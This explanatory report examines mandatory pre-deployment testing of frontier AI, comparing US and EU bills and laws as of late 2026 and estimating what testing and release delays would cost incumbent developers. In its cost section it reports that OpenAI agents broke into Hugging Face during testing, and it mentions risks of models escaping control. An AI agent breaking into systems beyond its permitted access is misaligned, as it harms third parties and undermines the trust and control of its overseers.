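# Mandatory Pre-Deployment Testing of Frontier AI and the Adjustment Costs of Incumbents

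## The basic terms of testing mandates and adjustment costs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and only a small number of companies train them. Several governments are considering laws that would require these companies to have each new model tested by an outside party before release. The tests would check for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The companies bought their equipment and planned their releases before any such law existed, so a testing requirement would force them to change how they work. The cost of that change affects both what they do voluntarily and what they ask of legislators.

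### A finished model and a 30-day test

Suppose a company has just finished training a model and plans to launch it in ten days. Its data centre is full of chips it bought to run the model for customers. A new law then gives an outside examiner 30 days to test the model before any customer may use it, so the launch slips by at least 20 days.

The company is invented, but the 30-day review period comes from a real bill. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026. The bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, 30 days to review a model before release, which could be extended by another 30.

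The company in the example is a *frontier developer*, meaning it trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Officials cannot measure "highest current capability" directly, so laws define frontier developers by computing power, spending or revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another bill, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places heavier duties on companies with large revenues and AI budgets.

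It is also an *incumbent*, meaning a frontier developer that already has large infrastructure, released models and customers when someone proposes a standard. A start-up that begins work a year after the law takes effect can include the 30 days in its first schedule, while the incumbent has to redo an existing one.

A *pre-deployment test* is an examiner's assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities or safeguards, completed before release. The FRONTIER Act excludes from its definition of "deploy" any access that a third party receives mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Otherwise, giving the examiner access would itself count as releasing the model before the test was complete. The NSA review would apply again when a developer deploys a substantially modified model, so a developer that often reworks its models could face the wait several times a year.

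A *testing standard* is a set of rules for what to test, who does the testing and what counts as passing. Companies can agree on a standard among themselves without a law. A *mandate* is a legal duty to meet a testing standard, backed by penalties or by a power to block a model's release.

### What the examiner's finding can lead to

Suppose the examiner finds on day 20 that the model can plan a working attack on a power grid. The kind of mandate determines what happens next.

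Under an information-only mandate, the examiner reports the finding to the developer and the government, but the developer may still launch on day 31. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on one such proposal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not stop the release. Developers could also release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, a provision known as *default approval*.

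If the law requires publication, the developer may still launch, but customers, insurers and journalists can first read the test result about the power grid. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risk assessments no later than the day it deploys the model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This is weaker than publishing an outside examiner's result, because the developer writes the report itself and may black out sensitive passages.

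A mandate can also block the release. A U.S. Senate bill, S.2938, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without first meeting the bill's duties, which include handing over detailed information about the system's training and design. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Such a ban can require a developer either to take part in a test or to pass it, and a developer with a dangerous model may be able to take part but not pass. The American AI Security Act comes closer to requiring a pass. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations in order to deploy, although this bill also contains a default approval.

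A 30-day wait fixed by law costs the developer the same whatever the examiner's powers. If the examiner can also block a release, the developer faces more uncertainty. It cannot promise customers a product on day 31, and it has reason to spend more on safeguards beforehand. Some of that uncertainty exists without any testing law. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

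### Why money already spent cancels out

A *sunk cost* is money that a firm has spent and cannot recover. Guenzel (2020) observes that nearly every corporate investment includes some sunk costs. The cost of the electricity used to train a model is entirely sunk. The cost of the chips is only partly sunk, because the developer could recover some of it by selling them.

An *adjustment cost* is the additional cost of moving from present practice to the standard. In the example, it includes the staff who help the examiner, the examiner's secure access, any repairs to the safeguards, and the lost weeks. The *installed base* is the existing stock of equipment, products and users tied to present practice. London, for example, kept gas street lamps after other European capitals had switched to electric light. Its streets were already lit, so it had less to gain from switching than a city without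 street lighting.

It is tempting to think that a developer which has spent a fortune on a model must, for that reason, resist a delay. Simple subtraction shows otherwise. Let *S* be the sunk cost. Let *A* be what the developer will earn from today onwards if it tests first, after paying the adjustment cost, and let *B* be what it will earn from today onwards if it releases at once. Counting the past, the two options are worth *A* − *S* and *B* − *S*. The difference between them is

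(*A* − *S*) − (*B* − *S*) = *A* − *B*.

The sunk cost has dropped out, because it lowers the payoff of both options equally.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has spent 60 on training a model and would bring in 100 by releasing it immediately or 95 by testing it first. The developer makes 40 by releasing immediately and 35 by testing. If training had cost 200, it would lose 100 by releasing immediately and 105 by testing. Immediate release is better by 5 in both cases, so the cost of training does not affect the choice. If customers would pay more for a tested model, so that testing first brought in 103, the developer should test, whatever training had cost.

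### Four ways in which past investment still matters

The argument excludes only costs that are the same under every option. When past investment changes what the developer stands to gain or lose from now on, that effect belongs in *A* and *B*.

Idle equipment is the clearest case. Chips that the developer bought for the new model may sit unused while the examiner works. The price of the chips is sunk, but the income they would have earned in those weeks is not, because the developer loses it only if it has to wait. The loss grows with the size of the data centre and shrinks if the developer can use the chips for something else in the meantime, such as running older models or training the next one.

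The new rule can also make assets less valuable. A developer may own a model whose safeguards need months of rework to pass, or software for shipping weekly updates that is of little use when each major update needs a review. The adjustment cost is the fall from the asset's current value, not from its original price. That fall is very small if the asset would have become obsolete within the month anyway.

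A developer that borrowed to build its data centre owes the same interest whether it launches on day 10 or day 31, so the debt cancels out of the subtraction, as a sunk cost does, unless the developer needs the launch income to make the payment. In that case, a short delay can cause a default or force the developer to borrow again on worse terms. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) give reasons why a rational person may take past spending into account. These include financial and time constraints, the information that past spending can carry, and the effect it can have on reputation. The subtraction still holds, because in each case the past has changed a future payoff.

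Finally, a larger investment gives a developer more reason to lobby. If one developer has ten times the data-centre capacity of another and keeps it equally busy, cutting the review from 30 days to 15 saves it roughly ten times as much, so it can justify spending more on persuading legislators. Investment may also influence legislators directly. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear-industry executive who planned to get plants under construction before opponents could challenge the licences. Once construction had begun, he expected, "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer accepted that he might be right about how people typically reason, but called the reasoning irrational. A sounder argument is that a finished plant needs only its running costs to produce electricity, so closing it gives up more future benefit than cancelling a planned one, and the same holds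 for a finished model.

### Games and stable outcomes

So far *A* and *B* have been fixed numbers, but in practice they depend on what other developers do. A 20-day delay, for example, is worse when a rival launches in the meantime. Economists model such situations as *games*. A game consists of players, the choices available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The players need not be hostile, and the payoff may be money or anything else they care about.

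An outcome of a game is stable, or a *Nash equilibrium*, if no player could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. For example, when two cars approach each other on a narrow road, they pass safely if both drivers keep to their left or both keep to their right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other right. When everyone drives on the left, a driver who switches alone gains nothing and risks a crash, so driving on the left is stable. Driving on the right is stable for the same reason. A game in which each player's best choice is to do what the others do, so that more than one outcome can be stable, is a *coordination game*.

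A stable convention is not necessarily the best one. A country might drive on the left even though all its drivers would prefer the right, perhaps because cars built for the right are cheaper. No driver can bring about the change alone, but a law that sets a date for it can. After that date the law needs little policing, since no driver wants to be the only one on the wrong side.

Testing may resemble the convention of driving on one side of the road, where each driver does best by doing what the others do. If customers come to expect a test result from every developer, one that skips the test loses business. If nobody tests, a developer that waits 30 days only falls behind. Universal testing and no testing would then both be stable. But the comparison fails if a developer gains most by releasing early while its rivals wait for their results. Universal testing would then need enforcement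 to be stable.

### Adoption, passage and compliance

In deciding whether to adopt a testing standard voluntarily, each developer compares *A* with *B*. The United States is trying a voluntary approach. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, President Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and directed agencies to set up a scheme under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Even an optional scheme can involve adjustment. A note by the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for those 30 days. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Rep.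 Gottheimer called the order a step in the right direction but objected that its purely voluntary nature "lacks real teeth".

Whether a legislature can pass a mandate is a separate question with different players: legislators, the executive, and developers acting as lobbyists. A law could pass even if every developer refused to test voluntarily, and developers who adopted a standard voluntarily could persuade legislators that no law is necessary. According to CNA, Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law as of mid-October 2026, and Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill.

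Whether a mandate would hold once passed depends on whether developers comply. A developer weighs the adjustment cost against the penalty and the chance of incurring it. For a large incumbent, a fixed daily fine may be less than a new model earns in a day. Compliance also depends on the law's wording. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years after its passage still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. The institute also judged that the requirement in the CAISI proposal would bind only in proportion to the agency's capacity. If the examiner has too few staff and the law contains a default approval, the developer in the example can launch an untested model on day 31 without breaking any rule.

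## Testing requirements in force and proposed in late 2026

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union makes a frontier developer wait for an outside test result before releasing a model. American state laws require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, while European law requires them to evaluate their own models. Congress has not passed any of the several bills that would require more.

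A *pre-deployment gate* is a rule that forbids a developer to release a model until a test is complete, or until the model has passed it. Some of the proposals contain a weaker measure that lets officials halt a model they find dangerous. This burdens most developers much less, because it delays a launch only if an official uses the power, while a gate delays every model, including harmless ones.

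Two of the federal bills contain a pre-deployment gate: the American AI Security Act, with its 30-day review by the NSA, and S.2938, which would forbid deployment until a developer had met the bill's duties. A draft under negotiation in the Senate may become a third. The other measures in the table rely on disclosure, periodic audits, voluntary testing, developers' own evaluations or a halting power.

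| Measure | Coverage | What is tested or checked, and by whom | Timing | Power to block a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June and August framework | Developers of the models most capable of hacking, if they choose to take part | Hacking ability, by federal agencies | Up to 30 days of early access | None | Framework complete; voluntary |
| White House accord of 29 September | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia | Safety, by internal and external auditors | No review period reported | None | Signed; voluntary |
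| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Compliance with safety plans, by auditors; adequacy of risk controls, by licensed verifiers | Yearly audit; continuous verification | Emergency orders only | In House committees; one sponsor is revising it |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of "covered foundation models" | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, by the NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | In House committees |
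| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Still in dispute in September | Not yet public | Yes, with a right to go to court | No text as of mid-September |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Developer's own risk assessment; outside evaluation optional | No review period | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Developer's own risk assessment; outside evaluation optional | No review period | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
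| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law's safety duties, by an independent auditor | Yearly | None | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards, by the developer | No review period | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | In force |

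### Voluntary testing under the June order

The Trump administration briefly considered a stronger measure than the one it adopted. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that in response Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order under which developers would release such models only "after they've been proven safe".

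The order that President Trump signed on 2 June contains no such condition. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it expressly creates no mandatory system of licences, permits or advance clearance. Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm.

According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintain a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". In August, Stanciuc's (2026) *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reported that the White House had completed the framework on time and that talks on the next steps had begun.

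Defining coverage this way makes planning harder than a computing threshold does. Before training, a developer can estimate whether a model will use more than 10²⁶ operations, but it cannot know whether the finished model will cross a classified threshold of hacking ability.

Accounts of the order differ on when the 30 days end. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) says the government gets access for up to 30 days before a model's broader release. MeriTalk says it gets access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners". If MeriTalk is right, a developer that gives those partners two more weeks with the model would launch about six weeks after the government first received it.

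The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary "in form" and points out that the government is using it to set up classified benchmarks, which the NSA administers, and a government-managed review window. A later mandate could use both. The American AI Security Act would make testing by the NSA compulsory, and by then the agency would already have experience testing models.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, runs separate voluntary testing. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before public release. These agreements cover national security implications more broadly, so a developer may deal with two sets of government testers even though no law requires it to deal with either.

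The government can also restrict a model under laws unrelated to testing. According to CSIS, it issued an export-control directive on 12 June that barred people without US citizenship from using the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. CNA reported a suspension of nearly three weeks, which appears to be the same episode. A developer could therefore take part in every voluntary test and still be ordered to withdraw its model.

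The White House accord of 29 September added company commitments to the government's testing scheme. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the signatories as Trump and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. They agreed mainly to voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation but is not itself a mandate.

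### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace voluntary commitments with legal duties that grow with a developer's size. Every covered company would have to publish a report with each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it.

A "large" frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. A developer must meet both, so a company with $6 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending would be large but not very large.

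The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds by regulation, but the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives it no power to lower them. If more efficient training methods allowed a company to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would probably have to amend the law to cover it.

#### Safety plans and yearly audits

Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction or cyber weapons, certain crimes a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

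Each framework would have to explain how the developer decides whether to deploy a model and uses a third party to assess the risk and the safeguards. An independent auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed its framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other.

This arrangement could make a company's own promise a legally binding condition of release. If a developer's framework said it would not release a model that can plan a working attack on a power grid, releasing one would break the law, and the penalty could reach $1 million per violation per day. But the developer could change its framework and would have 30 days after a major change to publish its reasons, so it could relax the rule, release the model and explain the change afterwards. The main safeguard is that the framework would always have to meet minimum requirements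 that the Commerce Department would set.

#### Licensed verifiers

Very large developers would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain which benchmarks and methods it would use. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete.

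The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The test sets no fixed limit on a model's capabilities. Two verifiers could agree on how dangerous a model is and still reach different verdicts because one expects larger benefits from it.

Rep. Trahan's office describes the verifier's work as "ongoing assessment", with access to unredacted records at any time. Its summary mentions no approval that a developer must obtain before launch, so the verification scheme is continuous oversight rather than a condition of deployment. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and only the Secretary could then stop the model.

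#### Emergency orders

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. If a final order immediately followed a provisional one, a model could be off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. That is more than twice as long as the longest review under the American AI Security Act.

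The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order took effect, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. It could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

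No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That clause may not prevent another directive like the one of 12 June, because the government issued that directive under export-control powers.

#### Status and the November revision

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science Committee.

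Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. The original bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Under the revision, a state law would survive if it protected the public more strongly than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

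None of these reported changes would make deployment conditional on testing. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan had not released the full text as of 29 November.

### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that the agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The tests under the June order cover only hacking.

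With the full extension, a developer that handed over a model on 1 March might have to wait until 30 April. Carrying out the NSA's recommendations could then take more time. Under the bill, a model is approved by default if the review is unfinished when the time runs out, which limits how long the review can delay deployment.

The Commerce Department would later settle many of the details in regulations, written in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Until it did, a developer could not be sure how an examiner would apply terms such as "substantial modification", which decide how often a company must go through the review.

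Rep. Gottheimer chose the NSA because, he argues, outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. Clearances matter if the most informative tests use classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers instead, although it would let them subcontract specialised parts of an assessment.

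Reps. Gottheimer and Lawler announced the bill in September and introduced it on 10 November. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

### Unfinished proposals in Congress

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that might let the government block the release of an AI model it judged unsafe. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would also have a *duty of care*, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the bill, which was based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

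Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The bill would create a gate if every model had to undergo that testing before launch, or a halting power like the one in the FRONTIER Act if officials could act only after learning of a danger by other means. No text was public on 14 September, so both were still possible.

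Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, exists only as an outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), a press release of 19 November, describes a bill with mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Rep. Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, said that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, and that the bill would bring in outsiders to check their work. She did not say whether a developer would have to wait for the outsiders to finish. The sponsors were still collecting comments on the legislative text.

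The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a powerful AI system to be slowed or shut down after an incident, but it is not a testing requirement. One of its sponsors, Rep. Ted Lieu, is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Each of these proposals will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it must start over in committee.

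### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, assess the risks of their models and report critical incidents to the state. The law does not require outside evaluation, but developers must disclose whether they used any.

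Under SB 53, the developer in the earlier example could launch its model on schedule. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by then, but it would not have to wait for anyone to check the assessment. Even if it had found that the model could plan an attack on a power grid, the state could not block the release under this law. A developer that broke its own published framework could face a fine.

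California and New York both considered going further by requiring outside evaluation. CSIS reports that California legislators added this requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar requirement, but it met fierce opposition and the signed text omits it. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's deadlines depend on how serious the incident is.

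Illinois kept the requirement for outside evaluation in SB 315, which CSIS describes as a "hard obligation". Tam's *United States* specifies that independent compliance audits will take place every year from 2028. Developers do not have to pass an audit before releasing a model, so a developer that releases four models between audits can launch all four on its own schedule. The auditor may later find that a launch broke the rules, but customers will already have the model. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would also require outside evaluation, but CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, judged that the bill was far from final approval.

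The case for starting with disclosure is that legislators know little about which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that a legislature that acts too early may write ineffective rules into law, but that waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by letting developers, who have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

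This argument is stronger for risks that emerge gradually than for a single catastrophic release. Published frameworks and incident reports can show which tests work, but they arrive too late to prevent the harm they describe. The Carnegie report itself calls SB 53 a "first step". It also says that California needs better evaluation capacity, and that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment.

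### The European Union

Unlike the state laws, the EU AI Act directly requires developers to test for a broad range of dangers. Its strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and SB 53. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS concludes that the European rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

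Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to newly released models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines.

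The developer can do the testing itself. CSIS notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluation, which has been as controversial in Europe as in the American states. Developers may sign a code of practice to help them show compliance, and the code does call for independent external evaluators in some circumstances. A developer that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

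The developer also does not need the Commission's approval to launch a model. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. For an incumbent, this shifts much of the risk to after the launch. The company controls its release date, but a recall would interrupt a service that customers already use and that the company's data centres already support.

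## What testing would cost developers that have already built

The adjustment cost of a testing mandate has five parts: the test itself, secure access and staff for outside testers, delay to release, repair and retesting after a failed test, and changes to how the developer trains and releases models. Published estimates mostly cover the test and its paperwork, which cost little relative to a large incumbent's budget. They leave out delay, which is likely to cost far more.

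| Part | Once or for every model? | Does it grow with the size of the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Every model, though testers can reuse a benchmark for several models | Little; it depends more on the model's abilities and the number of dangers tested |
| Secure access and staff | Secure systems once, then upkeep; staff time for every model | Somewhat, because more teams hold relevant information |
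| Delay | Every model that has to wait | Yes, with the revenue the model would bring in |
| Repair and retesting | Only models that fail | The repair, little; the extra delay, yes |
| Changes to procedures | Mostly once, then upkeep | Somewhat, with the number of models and products |

### The price of a test

At the low end, a high-quality set of evaluations might cost about $235,000. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) calculated that this was 0.12% of the $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3% of the $78 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4. She called the calculation "back-of-the-napkin math" and did not itemise it. Her figure for Gemini excludes staff pay, so the evaluations would be an even smaller share of Google's total spending on the model.

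The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a fuller calculation, estimating the cost of Article 28b, the strictest set of rules for general-purpose models under negotiation in the EU in December 2023. The estimate covers extra internal evaluations, an external evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system (written procedures for checking the company's own work). Together these would add 1.34% to the investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, but only 0.07% for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

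The memo's cost components add up to about €0.8 million for the smaller model and €1.4 million for the larger one, although the larger one costs 33 times as much to build. The external evaluation makes up €101,000 of the lower total and €410,000 of the higher. The memo assumes that outside experts charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month for one to three months. It adds a flat fee of €30,000, based on what companies pay to certify products such as cars and medical devices. AI evaluations had no market price to use instead, because academics and non-profits were doing the work.

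Both estimates are now out of date, because testers increasingly have to examine models working as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and each task can take many calls to the model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one research project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages less than $2 a run, but costs vary widely. Testing one frontier model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829.

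Tests for dangerous abilities can cost much more because they need problems the model has not seen. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp describes a request to build a harder hacking test from serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and buyers including the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, at least twice Wilson's figure for a whole set of evaluations. Testers could reuse the flaws on several models, but only until the flaws became public.

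A recent investigation provides another figure. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, then examined how about 1,200 agents had behaved. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages, and that the work took six days instead of the planned two. Examiners who test agents before release may also have to read long records of what the agents did, so the figure gives a rough idea of what thorough testing can cost.

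OpenAI supplied this access free, however, and METR took no payment for the assessment, in line with its standing policy, according to METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. The $400,000 is therefore not a price anyone paid, and it also excludes the researchers' time. The access probably cost OpenAI less than $400,000. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that’s costing OpenAI millions*, cites a report that OpenAI sells computing at a 70% margin, which would put its own cost at about $120,000.

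A market price may emerge if governments license testers. In August 2026 California's legislature passed SB 813, which would have the state certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. Until a market price exists, the evidence suggests that a serious test costs between a few hundred thousand dollars and a few million. Even $5 million would be only 0.5% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and expected the largest runs to exceed $1 billion by 2027. If that growth continues, the cost of testing will shrink relative to the cost of training unless it grows as fast.

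### Access, security and staff

An outside test also takes up the time of the developer's employees. The Future Society assumes that one and a half full-time employees support the external evaluators throughout. Based on its figures, staff pay would be about €103,000 for each three-month evaluation of the largest model, nearly half of the total cost.

The memo counts legal officers among the support staff but leaves out the time of senior managers. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, discuss a related exercise, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. Managers have to negotiate the terms, employees sit for interviews, and lawyers oversee which documents the reviewer sees. The work takes longer if the information is scattered across many teams, which is more likely in a large company.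 But some costs are the same however small the review, so they weigh more heavily on a small developer.

Outside access also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had found a badly secured application on its systems and stolen a key to an AI developer's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in credits, which the developer had given METR for free, on models that were already public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that METR found no sign that the attacker had accessed sensitive information. A thief who obtained an unreleased model could do the developer much more damage.

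Homewood and colleagues suggest precautions that other industries already use, such as logging every file a reviewer opens, keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room and vetting reviewers as if they were new employees. A developer can set up most of this once and reuse it for later models.

Testing costs developers more as auditors get deeper access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two levels are not yet technically feasible, and only the highest would allow auditors to rule out serious deception by the company.

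Software can reduce the risk by letting an examiner run a secret test on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. OpenMined, which develops such software, demonstrated the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the demonstration used GPT-2, a small, old model, in place of a frontier model, and five rows of sample data in place of a confidential biosecurity test. The computation took just over a minute. The demonstration provides little evidence of what it would cost to run a full set of tests on a frontier model this way.

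Testers also need computing capacity. Many share one connection to a new model, with a cap on usage, and some told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. A mandate that guaranteed enough access would require the developer to reserve chips for testers shortly before launch, when it may also want those chips for customers.

### What 30 days of delay would cost

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a new model would add $10 billion a year to a developer's revenue, spread evenly over the year. A 30-day wait then postpones

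$10 billion × 30/365 ≈ $0.8 billion.

That is about 3,500 times Wilson's estimate for a set of evaluations. A developer that complains about the cost of testing is therefore probably more worried about the delay than the price of the tests. The loss also grows with the size of the firm. The same wait would postpone only $8 million for a model that would add $100 million a year.

How much of the $0.8 billion the developer loses depends on what ends the model's sales. If the model sells for one year from its launch, the developer still earns $10 billion, but 30 days later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that delay costs it about $80 million. If a rival will instead replace the model on a fixed date, each day of waiting removes a day of sales, and the developer loses the full $0.8 billion in revenue.

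Frontier models are replaced quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one capability index, and the median model to top it has stayed there for seven weeks. If a developer with that typical 49-day lead spent 30 days waiting for testing, it would have 19 days left, assuming its rivals kept to their release dates. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could extend its review to 60 days, and a rival might then overtake the model before any customer had used it.

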